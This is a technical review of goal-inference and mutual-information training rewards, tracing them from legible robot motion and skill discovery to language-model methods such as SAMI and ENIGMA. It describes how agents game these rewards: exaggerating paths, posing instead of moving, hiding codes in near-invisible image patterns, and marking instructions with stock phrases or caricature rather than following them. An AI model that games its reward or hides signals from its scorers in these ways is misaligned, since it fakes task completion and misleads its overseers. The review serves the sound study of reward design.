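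The distribution of scores suggested why. With the most exaggerated path, nearly everyone stopped the video to guess either almost at once or when the dot had nearly arrived. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore ran a second study with 90 people, who saw the first half of the movement, then named the goal and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. With confident wrong answers counted against the score, confidence was higher at β = 40 than at 0 or 320. The paper gives p = 0.45 for the follow-up comparison, presumably a misprint, because the reported test statistic (t = 2.43 with 57 degrees of freedom) gives about 0.02. The result was much clearer on a different question, where people who saw the β = 320 path believed far more strongly that the dot was heading for neither goal (t = 5.7).

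The planner's legibility score can only rise as the limit loosens, because a looser limit allows every path that a tighter one allowed. Human recognition, however, stopped improving once the limit reached 40. An agent trained on the score alone would keep exaggerating long after this had stopped helping people recognise its goal. It is less certain that the agent would become harder to read, since the evidence for a decline in recognition comes from one study of a dot on a screen, at one moment in its movement.

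### Every path ends at the goal

In all these experiments, exaggeration made the robot's path longer, but the robot still reached its target because the planner searches only among paths that end there. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, even defines legible motion as a kind of functional motion, which "reaches the goal and avoids collisions". A pure goal-inference reward does not restrict the agent to paths that reach the goal.

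The planner's formulas imply that, without a fixed endpoint, the best plan in the example with coordinates would be to head right immediately and keep going. The legibility score gives the final moment a weight of zero, so arriving earns nothing. Approaching the row of objects earns nothing earlier either, because y has dropped out. Failing to arrive counts equally against both objects, so it cancels out.

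The trust region wouldn't prevent this, because the squared-speed cost measures how much the hand moves, regardless of where it ends up. With a cap on that cost and no fixed endpoint, the hand would use all of its allowed movement to go sideways. Scoring only the last moment wouldn't help either, since resting on the target gives a posterior of 0.88 and hovering well to its right gives 0.993. The endpoint constraint, which isn't part of the score, makes the hand pick the object up.

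Dragan and Srinivasa didn't run the planner without its endpoint, so this is derived rather than observed. The closest thing to a test is Lepers and colleagues' planner, which had trouble reaching its goal once the observer was nearly certain of it. A learned scoring model might respond to arrival in a way that the distance formula can't, but only through its comparison between instructions, which is where arrival cancelled out here.

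### Showing and doing

People exaggerate too when they want to be understood. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing*, compared people who were performing a task with people who were demonstrating it. Their model treats the demonstrator like the speaker in the rational speech acts model, with trajectories in place of words. The observer expects ordinary, efficient behaviour, and the demonstrator favours trajectories that give this observer a high posterior for the goal g:

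P_show(τ | g) ∝ P(g | τ)^α

The larger α is, the more the demonstrator concentrates on the most revealing trajectory. This model also needs limits, so for the first experiment Ho and colleagues considered only trajectories of at most four steps that an ordinary doer would produce with a probability above one in a million. Without a meaningful penalty on path length, the model predicts that the demonstrator will loop, returning to a square again and again to repeat a revealing move. Lepers and colleagues' agent behaved similarly at the edge of its visible row.

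In the first experiment, 59 people moved through a small grid with three possible goals. One group, the doers, earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The other group, the demonstrators, earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after seeing only their moves. Two of the goals could be reached by routes of equal length, one of which was more ambiguous. In three attempts at each of these goals, the demonstrators took the less ambiguous route 1.82 times on average and the doers 1.05 times. The model predicted no difference for the third goal, but demonstrators swerved on the way in more trials (0.83 on average, against 0.26), perhaps to make their final approach look deliberate.

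The second experiment had 58 participants and used a grid with tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the player two points, and demonstrators had to convey which colours were safe. They walked across several safe colours when they could have used only white tiles, and they revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the doers. But the two groups won about the same number of points. Demonstrators kept the points they earned, so they had a reason to finish, and they lost no points by walking in circles on safe tiles.

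*Communication in Action*, by Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), offers a more general theory that separates instrumental goals, which concern the state of the world, from belief-directed goals, which concern what an observer comes to think. A father showing his daughter how to tie her shoes wants the shoes tied and wants her to learn, and he has to balance the two when they conflict. An agent with a pure goal-inference reward has only belief-directed goals. The human evidence therefore suggests that exaggeration is a normal response to an audience, but it is weak evidence of what people would do if they gained nothing from completing the task.

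### The case for exaggeration

The benefits of exaggeration can outweigh its drawbacks. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with a real robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the person had to work out which one and collect the matching ingredients. Each person worked with legible, predictable and functional motion; functional motion reached the cup without collisions but in no particular style. People coordinated better with the legible robot than with the predictable one, and they preferred it. They also rated its movements as closer to what they had expected, although they were less predictable by the theory's definition. This effect disappeared in a follow-up study that removed the need to guess the cup.

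Dragan's thesis reports that going from predictable to legible motion mattered less than going from functional to predictable motion. Part of that difference comes from the study's design, because the researchers generated several functional paths for each reach and chose the least legible. Ho and colleagues found that machines benefited too, as a standard algorithm for inferring rewards from behaviour recovered the tiles' true values better from demonstrators than from doers.

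These are good reasons to build legible robots, but they don't carry over easily to a training reward. The tea-maker benefited because they didn't know which cup was the robot's goal and could use that information. During training with a goal-inference reward, the system that computes the reward already has the instruction, so the agent's exaggeration informs nobody and the extra effort only raises the reward. The argument would apply again if the trained agent later worked beside people, provided that they interpreted its movements roughly as the scoring model did.

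### Adjustable legibility

Recent work makes exaggeration adjustable. It uses diffusion policies, networks that learn from demonstrations to start with random noise and remove it step by step until a usable trajectory remains. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) generated many curved paths from a start to a target and scored each one with a Gaussian observer like the one on the line. They then trained a network to produce a path for any requested level from −1 (as ambiguous as possible) through 0 (predictable) to 1 (as legible as possible). A second network turns the path into robot actions.

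At the most legible setting, the robot reached its target in every test, both in two dimensions and with a simulated arm in three. In the three-dimensional tests with the red block as target, it scored 3.88 for keeping away from the other block, compared with 3.05 for an ordinary diffusion policy and 3.94 for the most legible demonstrations. No people watched these movements, so the results cover only legibility as the formula defines it.

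Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, make a robot exaggerate its motion only when the scene requires it. They leave a trained diffusion policy unchanged and add two small networks, one trained on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and the other on the most efficient fifth. The robot uses the legible style if the alternative goal lies within an ellipse around the route to the target, and the efficient style otherwise. They compared this method with a plain diffusion policy and with their own reconstruction of Legibility Diffuser, a 2024 method that always steers away from the other goal. All the methods reached the target in more than 98% of runs, but the distances they travelled differed greatly, as the results for a simulated wheeled robot show. An efficiency of 0 corresponds to the longest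 path among the demonstrations and 1 to the shortest. Detachment measures distance from the other goal and gives the most weight to early moments.

| Method | Detachment, ambiguous scenes | Efficiency, ambiguous scenes | Detachment, clear scenes | Efficiency, clear scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diffusion policy | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Legibility Diffuser | 0.85 | 0.02 | 1.06 | −0.07 |
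| Jacquet Crétides and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.85 |

Legibility Diffuser drove about as far as the longest demonstration when the scene was ambiguous, and slightly further when the goal was obvious and the detour had no purpose. The switching method achieved somewhat less detachment in ambiguous scenes and took nearly the shortest path in clear ones. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues have run the system on a real robot arm but haven't yet tested it with observers.

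The high success rates are reassuring about legible robots but provide little evidence about goal-inference rewards. Every demonstration in both datasets ends at its target, so the training data fix the endpoint, as the 2013 planner did. The data also limit exaggeration, since a policy that imitates demonstrations rarely produces a path much more extreme than those it was trained on. Neither limit applies to an agent that learns by trial and error from the score. The detachment score doesn't include the target, so a robot that drove away from both goals would score very well.

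## What happens when the agent and its scorer learn together?

In legible motion, the observer is a formula that stays fixed while the robot plans. In unsupervised skill discovery, a branch of reinforcement learning, the observer is a network that learns alongside the agent. The agent receives an arbitrary code at the start of each episode and earns reward when the network can infer the code from its behaviour. Several groups have trained agents this way, so there is good evidence of how agents that learn by trial and error respond to a goal-inference reward when nothing fixes the endpoint. Because the codes carry no instructions for the agents to complete, the experiments measure how far the agents move and how useful their behaviour is for later tasks.

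### The training loop

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, wanted agents to acquire a repertoire of behaviours, or skills, before anyone gave them a task. Their method, DIAYN, draws a code z at random from N equally likely codes and keeps it for the whole episode. The policy sees the state and the code and chooses an action. The scoring model, which this field calls a discriminator, sees only the resulting state s and gives each code a probability q(z | s). The reward for that step is

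r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where p(z) = 1/N. As in the reward that Strouse and colleagues use, the ceiling is log N. The policy trains on this reward, and the discriminator trains on the visited states, each labelled with the code the agent had at the time. These two updates alternate until training ends.

A later method, DADS, has the form of a contrastive reward. Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, train a network to predict the next state s′ from the current state and the code. They divide the true code's score by the sum of the scores for L randomly drawn codes:

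r = log [ q(s′ | s, z) / Σᵢ q(s′ | s, zᵢ) ] + log L

Such rewards can produce useful behaviour. With DIAYN, a simulated two-legged runner called the half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards, do flips and fall over. On two classic control problems, balancing a pendulum and driving a weak car up a hill, some of the skills solved the task without the agent ever receiving the task's reward.

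Eysenbach and colleagues warned that a slight difference in states can distinguish two skills that are not meaningfully different, so they also rewarded the agent for acting randomly. A skill that acts randomly drifts about, so it stays recognisable only if it keeps well away from the others. They prove that in small grid worlds the best solution divides the states evenly among the skills and has each skill roam over its whole share, but they have no such guarantee for robots with many joints.

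### Why any difference will do

Suppose a simulated four-legged ant has two codes. Its policy starts with random weights, so the ant happens to bend one knee slightly more under code 1 than under code 2. The discriminator learns to use this difference to predict the code, so bending the knee more now earns more reward under code 1 and less under code 2. The policy widens the gap, which makes the discriminator's predictions more confident. This continues until there is almost no reward left to gain.

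The size of the gap at that point depends on how much the knee angle varies from moment to moment. If the variation is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the best possible discriminator is right this often:

| Gap between the two average angles | Codes identified correctly |
|---|---|
| 0.2σ | 54% |
| 2σ | 84% |
| 4σ | 98% |
| 6σ | 99.9% |

An ant that holds its knee steady to within a tenth of a degree needs a gap of only 0.6 degrees, so it never has to take a step. The percentages would be the same if every angle and its variation were a thousand times larger. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2022) gives this invariance as the general reason for the problem. Mutual information doesn't change when the states are rescaled or otherwise transformed reversibly, so infinitely many solutions are equally good, and training tends to find one that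 is easy to learn.

Which code goes with which behaviour is arbitrary too. Three behaviours can be matched to three codes in six ways, and all six earn the same reward. Using words as the codes wouldn't change this. Suppose the robot arm received the instructions "shelf", "sink" and "box", and its discriminator learned only from the arm's own attempts. The arm could put the cup in the sink whenever the instruction was "shelf", and the discriminator would learn to label that behaviour "shelf".

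*Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* (Xie, Bharadhwaj and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical walking robot. Whether the robot lifts a foot 9 cm or 10 cm hardly affects its walk, but a network that predicts motion accurately can tell the two heights apart. The policy could therefore use the height of one foot at one moment to indicate the code. The network could then easily distinguish skills that look almost identical to a person.

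Xie and colleagues also give an example of an actual collapse, in which their four-legged robot turned clockwise whatever the code was. The agent earned a task reward along with the reward for recognisable skills. The robot's behaviour fits the foot-height explanation, but the agent may have ignored the codes, and the paper gives no figures for how well the network could still identify the codes.

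### Agents that hardly move

Park and colleagues measured the distance between a trained agent's first and last states, with all state dimensions on a common scale. For both the half-cheetah and the ant, DIAYN and DADS produced smaller distances than a policy that acts at random. The ant learned to strike poses, probably because a body at rest is predictable, which makes its code easy to recover.

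Longer training could make the skills less useful. In one test, a second policy learned to steer the half-cheetah over hurdles by choosing among fixed skills. It did worse with DIAYN and DADS skills trained for 2 million episodes than with those trained for 500,000, even though training optimised the same reward throughout. Park and colleagues attribute this to the skills drifting from moving and jumping towards posing.

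Another of their tests comes closer to following an instruction. An agent represented as a point on a plane learned skills in episodes of ten steps, then had 100 steps to reach a randomly placed goal without further training. For DIAYN, Park and colleagues gave the agent the code that the discriminator predicted for the goal's position. The table shows the share of goals reached by DIAYN and by their method, LSD. In the last column, DIAYN trained from one fixed starting point, and the policy's input did not include the agent's position.

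| Goal coordinates between | LSD | DIAYN | DIAYN, fixed start |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 and 10 | 100% | 41% | 100% |
| −20 and 20 | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| −40 and 40 | 100% | 12% | 35% |
| −80 and 80 | 92% | 5% | 15% |

The first row counts in DIAYN's favour. With a fixed start and goals in the region it had trained on, being recognisable went together with reaching the goal. Both versions of DIAYN did much worse on goals further away.

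The discriminator's low confidence in unfamiliar states also keeps agents near where they start. Strouse and colleagues tested this in a grid of four connected rooms, where an agent could learn at most 103 distinguishable skills. Agents trained on the plain reward never learned more than 30 and barely left the first room. The researchers then trained several discriminators side by side and added a bonus wherever they disagreed, since disagreement suggests an unfamiliar place. With the bonus, agents explored all four rooms, and the best runs learned about 90 skills. These agents also reached more of the goals in a separate test. A simple bonus for rarely visited places helped about as much in this small environment.

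The finding about static skills comes largely from researchers proposing rival methods, who ran DIAYN and DADS themselves. DIAYN's own paper shows an ant that walks in curves and jumps. Some earlier successes relied on giving the discriminator only the agent's position, so the agent couldn't make its skills distinguishable by bending its joints in place. But later papers still support the finding. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025) describes methods based on mutual information as usually preferring static skills, and *COLLIE* (2026) says they may lead to static behaviour.

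### Blurring what the scorer sees

To fix this, Xie and colleagues add random noise to the discriminator's input. This makes similar trajectories harder to tell apart, so the policy has to produce larger differences. They give no measurements of how well this worked, but the calculation for the ant's knee shows why it should. If the noise on the foot's height has a standard deviation of 5 cm, the best possible guess at whether the true height is 9 or 10 cm is right only 54% of the time. The two heights would have to differ by 20 cm for the guess to be right 98% of the time.

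An agent can overcome the noise by repeating its signal. If it holds its foot at the chosen height for 100 frames, and the noise in each frame is independent, a discriminator that averages all the frames is right 84% of the time. Someone also has to decide how much noise to add to each part of the state, because a tilt of a few degrees may be irrelevant in a robot's leg but important in a full cup.

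Another remedy penalises the agent for revealing its code through the wrong variables. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) describes DUSDi, a method that rewards information about the code in a chosen target variable and penalises it in the others. If the target is the cup's position, the agent loses reward when its code can be inferred from a foot or gripper. The designer has to name the right variable, which is already much of the work of writing a reward by hand.

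### Paying for distance

LSD, the method of Park and colleagues, rewards the agent for how far it travels. It starts from an ordinary discriminator for codes that are lists of numbers. A network φ turns each state into a list of the same length, and the discriminator takes the change in φ over the episode as its estimate of the code. Writing Δ for that change, φ(last state) − φ(first state), the log-probability of the true code is, up to a constant,

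−½ ‖z − Δ‖² = Δ · z − ½ ‖Δ‖² − ½ ‖z‖²

The first term on the right grows as the agent moves further in the direction the code indicates. The second penalises large changes, and the third doesn't depend on what the agent does. LSD keeps only the first term. On its own, that term would let φ inflate its numbers while the agent stood still, so LSD adds a constraint:

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y

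Now φ can't change by more than the state does. With a code of length 1, a reward of 10 requires the state to change by at least 10 units, and the reward is limited only by how far the agent can get. In the ant experiments, removing any part of this design sharply reduced the area the agents covered. With 16 separate codes, the ant learned five ways of moving, six rotations, three poses and two flips.

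Rewarding distance alone causes a different failure, because the agent can earn reward while ignoring its code. Suppose there are two codes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the agent runs 10 units in the same direction under both. If φ maps that run to (10, 0), the agent earns 10 under the first code and 0 under the second, an average of 5. Park and colleagues therefore centre the codes on zero, as (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The same run now earns 10 and −10, which average to 0. The reward still has to compare codes, but it can do so by simple subtraction, which never levels off.

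How distance is measured matters as much as whether it is rewarded. In a simulated kitchen with 13 possible tasks, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle, LSD's skills completed only 2, compared with 4 for DIAYN and none for DADS. LSD's robot arm could travel a long way in state space just by waving about, so it had no reason to touch anything. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* counts a change of state as large if the agent's current skills rarely produce it. Once the arm can slide the cabinet open, that change becomes common and earns less reward, so the agent moves on to the kettle and the microwave. The agent's skills completed 10 of the 13 tasks on average, without it being told what the tasks were.

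The pixel distance between two camera images means little. In *METRA*, Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) define the distance between two states as the smallest number of steps needed to get from one to the other. In practice, they require φ to change by at most 1 per step. Among the methods they compared, METRA was the only one that learned from images alone to make a simulated quadruped and humanoid move in different directions.

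### Was mutual information to blame?

Park, Rybkin and Levine present METRA as a replacement for mutual information. In *Can a MISL Fly?*, Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue that most of its success is compatible with the older framework. They show that METRA trains φ in approximately the same way as InfoNCE trains a contrastive scoring model. The important difference is in the agent's reward. Earlier methods paid the agent according to

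score of its own code − log( average of exp(score) over all codes )

METRA's reward includes only the first part. Zheng and colleagues identify the second part as discouraging exploration. They built a simpler method on the same principle, and it performed about as well as METRA on six control tasks.

Their analysis suggests that a contrastive scoring model is harmless by itself, and that agents stop moving because the reward is normalised over the alternatives. But a designer who uses instructions in ordinary language can't just drop the normalisation. Without it, the reward is the raw score again, and the arm that moves aimlessly near the table scores higher than the one that puts the cup on the shelf. METRA avoids this because its codes are centred on zero, so behaviour that is the same under every code gets no reward on average. A language model's raw scores aren't balanced in this way.

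More recent work changes what the distance measures. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) lists time, controllability and language among the distances used. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) explains the language version, in which a model describes each state in text and the agent earns reward for reaching states whose descriptions differ. This is the closest skill discovery comes to a scoring model that reads ordinary language. A one-degree tilt of the knee would probably earn little, because the description would hardly change. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* first trains its encoder on recorded reference motions, so the codes correspond to recognisable movements from the start. *UpSkill* (2026) applies the mutual-information objective to language models.

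### Messages hidden in a map

The clearest example of a private code comes from CycleGAN, a system that learns to convert one kind of image into another without matched pairs. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turned photographs into maps, and another turned maps into photographs. The maps had to look like real maps, and a photograph converted to a map and back had to match the original. This second requirement resembles a goal-inference reward, with the photograph as the instruction and the map as the trajectory.

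The second network reconstructed photographs accurately from maps, which should have been impossible because a map leaves out most of what a photograph contains. In one case it reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof that the map showed as plain grey. When Chu and colleagues increased the contrast, they found faint patterns in parts of the map that had looked empty. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 damaged the reconstruction almost as much as any amount could, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed it. They added the noise only after training, so the test shows where the information was, but not that noise during training would have kept it out.

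The faint patterns worked as a systematic code. Chu and colleagues edited a tree into a photograph at one place, then at another, and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, the reconstructed photograph had both trees.

Chu and colleagues also tested a fixed receiver. They stopped training the second network and used its gradients to search for a map that would make it produce a particular photograph. Starting from almost any map, they found one that looked unchanged and produced the photograph they wanted. So a sender can exploit a network that has stopped learning. But this network had become easier to exploit during joint training, as the changes needed to steer it shrank. Chu and colleagues describe it as "cooperating" in the attack, and they note that the same attack on a variational autoencoder, another kind of image network, had needed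 visible changes.

### With a frozen scorer

A goal-inference reward for instructions would normally use a fixed pretrained model, which removes the purest form of the problem. A model that learned the word "shelf" from human text and images won't start classifying the sink as a shelf, however consistently the arm uses it. The six ways of matching behaviours to instructions therefore no longer earn the same reward. The foot-height code also fails unless the model already associates different heights with different instructions.

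The reward still has a ceiling, so the agent has no reason to go beyond the first difference that the model reliably detects. If the model can't distinguish 9 cm from 10 cm, the agent can't use that difference as a signal, much as if noise had been added. But Chu and colleagues' map network responded strongly to patterns that people couldn't see, so a designer can't assume that a difference invisible to people is also undetectable to the model. Their search could change every pixel and use the network's gradients. A robot arm that learns by trial and error has far less control over its camera image, but an agent that writes text or draws pictures can choose its output freely.

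Adding noise is easy with a frozen model, although the model may be less accurate on noisy input if it wasn't trained on any. Distance rewards are harder to adapt, because an instruction usually specifies where to stop. Park and colleagues acknowledge that LSD with continuous codes mainly learns to move as far as possible. An arm with that incentive would overshoot the shelf, like the agent on the line. In the point experiment, LSD could stop at goals only because its controller had the goal's coordinates and picked a new code at every step. An instruction in words doesn't supply those coordinates.

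Designers may also update the scoring model from time to time with the agent's latest trajectories. If they label each trajectory with the instruction the agent was given, this is DIAYN's training loop at a slower pace, and the instructions could gradually lose their connection to the outcomes they describe. Labelling each trajectory with what actually happened would avoid this, but someone would have to check each one. In Bahdanau and colleagues' system, the agent's attempts served only as counter-examples, so the network would have been trained to reject any private signal the agent developed.

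## Do language models trained this way follow instructions or merely mark them?

A language model can be both the agent and the scoring model, because the network that writes a response under one instruction can also calculate how probable that response would have been under another. *UpSkill* uses arbitrary codes, as skill discovery does, and relates its mutual-information objective to pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Other work uses instructions in plain English. A model trained on those might follow them, or it might only mark its text so that the instruction is easy to guess.

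*Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information: Learning to Follow Principles without Preference Labels* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) introduces SAMI, a method meant to train models to follow written principles without human ratings or example answers. A language model first writes principles and their opposites, for example that summaries should be brief or that they should be lengthy, and these are combined into constitutions. The model being trained then answers each query under two different constitutions. Training raises the probability of each answer under its own constitution, relative to that answer's probability under the other constitution and to the other answer's probability under the same constitution. The procedure doesn't check whether an answer obeys its constitution.

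For K constitutions c₁ … c_K and the answers y₁ … y_K written under them, SAMI maximises the average over j of

½ log [ π(yⱼ | cⱼ) / averageₖ π(yₖ | cⱼ) ] + ½ log [ π(yⱼ | cⱼ) / averageₖ π(yⱼ | cₖ) ]

where π is the model's own probability for an answer to the query. This is InfoNCE applied in both directions. The left half compares answers under one constitution. The right half compares constitutions for one answer, so apart from a constant it is half the logarithm of the contrastive posterior. Averaged over many queries, the comparison of constitutions gives a lower bound on the mutual information between constitution and answer. The comparison of answers gives one only under the extra assumption that the answers are equally probable overall. With two constitutions, the comparison of constitutions can reach at most log 2, or one bit.

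### One sentence is enough

Suppose the model wrote answer A under "be brief" and answer B under "be long-winded". The table gives invented probabilities for each answer under each constitution. Real answers are far less probable, but only the ratios matter.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| "Be brief" | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| "Be long-winded" | 0.003 | 0.004 |

Normalising each column gives the constitution that matches the answer a probability of 0.67 (0.006 / 0.009 for A and 0.004 / 0.006 for B). Normalising each row gives A a probability of 0.75 under "be brief" and B a probability of 0.57 under "be long-winded". The objective is 0.40 bits out of a possible 1.

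Now suppose each answer opens with a sentence that names its constitution, such as "As requested, I'll be brief". The model writes this opening with a probability of 0.5 under the matching constitution and 0.005 under the other, and the rest of the answer doesn't change. The objective rises to 0.99 bits. Making the brief answer any briefer would then barely raise the objective, so training would do little to shorten it.

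As in skill discovery, a model could also satisfy the formula by consistently mismatching instructions and behaviour, giving long answers to "be brief" and short ones to "be long-winded". Fränken and colleagues acknowledge that the pretrained model must already connect the principles with the right behaviour, at least weakly. The method also needs principles varied enough to provide useful contrasts.

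### What SAMI's models wrote

The training was very short. Each of three rounds restarted from the original model and used answers written by the previous round's model. The last round, which produced the final version of Mistral 7B, took six gradient steps on batches of 128 examples.

GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers and chose the one that fitted the constitution better. It chose the trained model's answer over the original's in 66% of comparisons on ordinary requests and 77% on potentially harmful ones. Against Mistral's own instruction-tuned version, the trained model won slightly more than half the time. On summaries, it won 71% of comparisons with the original but only 47% with the instruction-tuned version. These results are from 2024, and the models are small and old by current standards.

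The judge saw the constitution, so it might have favoured answers that claimed to follow it. Some of the published samples make such claims. The constitution asked for "detailed and insightful" answers, and when someone wanted to make a pumpkin pie, the trained model promised "a detailed and insightful recipe" but gave nearly the same recipe as the original model, with one ingredient fewer. When someone asked for an actor's email address, both models declined and suggested other ways to make contact, but the trained one added that the request was outside "the scope of my constitution". It opened both this answer and one about picking locks with "I understand your request, but it's important to note that".

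In other samples, the trained model did follow its principles. The original model explained how to pick the lock, whereas the trained model recommended a locksmith, as its constitution required. When asked for pranks with a pen, the original model refused. The trained model declined to suggest illegal or unethical pranks, citing "the constitution", and then offered five harmless ideas, although the first and last were identical.

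A model trained this way has therefore both restated the principle and reused stock phrases. Fränken and colleagues call the samples representative, but they didn't count how often either happened. Having a judge read the answers with such phrases removed would better show how much of the win rate came from behaviour. The strongest evidence that models do follow the instructions comes from Llama 3 70B, which was trained on 15 summary principles and their opposites. When it reasoned before answering, it beat its original version in 68% of comparisons on those principles and 67% on five new ones. It can't have memorised a stock phrase for a principle it had never seen, though it could have learned a general habit of restating whatever it was told.

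Fränken and colleagues warn that training for too long can make the model produce gibberish. They prevented this by keeping the number of steps small, because a KL penalty, the usual way to keep a model close to its starting point, hadn't helped in early tests. They also removed sampled answers that began with "I'm sorry", one possible stock phrase, so that the model wouldn't overfit to evasive replies.

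The dialogue answers also grew longer. Fränken and colleagues attribute this to how the loss is normalised, and they corrected the win rates by giving longer and shorter answers equal weight. The comparison between constitutions may be another reason. If each word of an answer is on average 2% more probable under its own constitution, an answer of 50 words identifies that constitution with a probability of about 0.73, and one of 200 words with about 0.98, even if the longer answer follows the constitution no better. But the answers became shorter when the constitution called for concise summaries.

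### Caricature

A model can also mark its instruction by overdoing it. *CoMPosT* (2023), which studies language models that simulate people, defines caricature as text that exaggerates the subject's defining characteristics in a way that makes the subject easier to identify. An accurate portrait can also be recognisable, because groups of people do differ in some of their opinions, so being identifiable isn't enough to make a text a caricature.

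A goal-inference reward measures identifiability and has no term for accuracy, so caricature is likely. SAMI adds to the incentive to caricature by contrasting opposite constitutions. If the only alternative to a harmless answer is one that disregards ethics, more caution always makes the constitution easier to recognise, as on the line with two goals. Adding a third constitution that required needless refusals would make the reward penalise excessive caution.

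The idea that these models merely mark instructions is still a prediction. SAMI's samples contain no clear case of it, though six gradient steps may have been too few for one to develop. Some instructions also ask for exaggeration, such as SAMI's principle calling for as much pirate jargon as possible. Asked to summarise a post about a break-up under that principle, the original Llama 3 offered the writer advice in pirate talk. The trained model retold the post in pirate talk, which is closer to a summary.

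### Equal information, opposite results

Models can carry much the same amount of information about their principles yet behave quite differently. In *ENIGMA*, Seneque, Ho and colleagues (2025) trained Google's one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on reasoning problems, with an editorial principle from Australia's public broadcaster in each prompt. The main reward checked only that the model put its reasoning and answer inside the right tags. A SAMI-style loss and a small mutual-information reward were meant to tie the reasoning to the principles.

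Two runs used the same real principles but different sets of invented negative ones. One set consisted largely of simple negations that repeated much of the original wording, while the other described contrary procedures in different words. Seneque and colleagues estimated how well the model's text identified its principle among three candidates, on a scale with a maximum of ln 3, about 1.10. They also tested the models on GPQA, which contains very hard science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

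| Training | Information about the principle | GPQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 13.6% | 38.1% |
| Format reward with random noise | 0.008 | 18.3% | 33.9% |
| ENIGMA, reworded negatives | 0.094 | 20.5% | 50.2% |
| ENIGMA, simple negations | 0.102 | 23.7% | 24.0% |

The run with slightly more information about its principles lost 14 points on TruthfulQA, while the other gained 12. Seneque and colleagues describe the worse run as "style over substance". They argue that a model is complying only on the surface if the text reveals the principle but the principle doesn't pick out the text. Their own figures don't support this, since the gap between the two measures was larger in the run that improved (0.140) than in the run that got worse (0.102).

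TruthfulQA scores are also an imperfect measure of honesty. The better model replied "I have no comment" when asked what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds, and the benchmark accepts that answer as correct. Evasive replies may therefore account for part of the gain. The information measure failed to separate good behaviour from bad in this case, but the experiment used one small model and reported one run per condition, so it doesn't show how often the measure fails.

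ENIGMA had several safeguards. The model received the mutual-information reward only when its format was correct and its text was not among the most uncertain fifth, and an automatic adjustment kept this reward at about 20% of the total. Training also penalised drift in the network's internal activations away from those of the original model. Both runs had all of these safeguards, which didn't prevent the decline in truthfulness.

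### When the right answer becomes less likely

The comparison between answers has its own degenerate solution. It appears in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method that trains a language model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *InfoPO*, show that DPO's loss is a special case of InfoNCE with one alternative:

loss = −log σ( β log [ π(preferred) / π₀(preferred) ] − β log [ π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) ] )

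Here π₀ is the starting model, β is a constant and σ turns the difference into a probability. Suppose training halves the probability of the preferred answer and cuts that of the rejected answer to a hundredth. With β = 1, the probability inside the logarithm rises from 0.5 to 0.98. The loss falls almost to zero even though the model has become less likely to give the preferred answer. The robot arm's odd gesture also earned its reward through contrast with the alternatives.

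Xiao and colleagues observed this decline in training runs with Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They explain it by the gradient for the rejected answer, which grows as that answer becomes less probable. The two answers often share words, so pushing one down drags the other with it. Their replacement loss is

−log π(preferred) + π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)

The left term depends on the preferred answer alone, so lowering the probability of the rejected answer can't compensate for lowering that of the preferred one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral scored 32.1% with this loss against 21.8% with DPO, and Llama scored 49.1% against 38.7%. The preferred answers still became somewhat less probable, but less so than under DPO. An older remedy, which adds a similar term to a contrastive loss, did slightly better on GSM8K with Mistral (33.1%) but much worse on a chat benchmark (8.9%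 against 21.6%). None of these losses rewards a model for revealing its instruction, so the results support only the narrower point that a contrast can improve while the answer it was meant to promote becomes less likely.

### Answers to altered instructions

A contrastive loss can teach a model to follow instructions if someone has verified the answers it promotes. *STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses instructions with an average of 7.8 requirements. It separates "soft" requirements, such as an encouraging tone, from "hard" ones that a program can check, such as valid JSON (a standard data format).

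For each instruction, a language model writes one answer to the full version and one to each of three altered versions, which drop half of the soft requirements, drop all of them, or reverse their meaning. Training then raises the probability of the first answer relative to the other three, all as replies to the original instruction. The answer to the version with half the requirements missing is nearly right, like holding the cup above the shelf. The answer to the full version is checked by rules, model judgments and human review before training starts, so the model trains towards an accepted answer, whereas SAMI's model trains on whatever it wrote.

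In the next stage, the model learns by trial and error, and its reward is the share of hard requirements that it meets according to the checking programs. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B met every requirement in a prompt on two benchmarks that also use automatic checks. IFBench's requirements differ more from those in the training data than the other benchmark's do.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench |
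|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 24.4% |
| Contrast with one altered instruction | 76.3% | 34.0% |
| Contrast with three | 79.4% | 38.4% |
| Contrast with three, then checked requirements | 87.0% | 44.2% |

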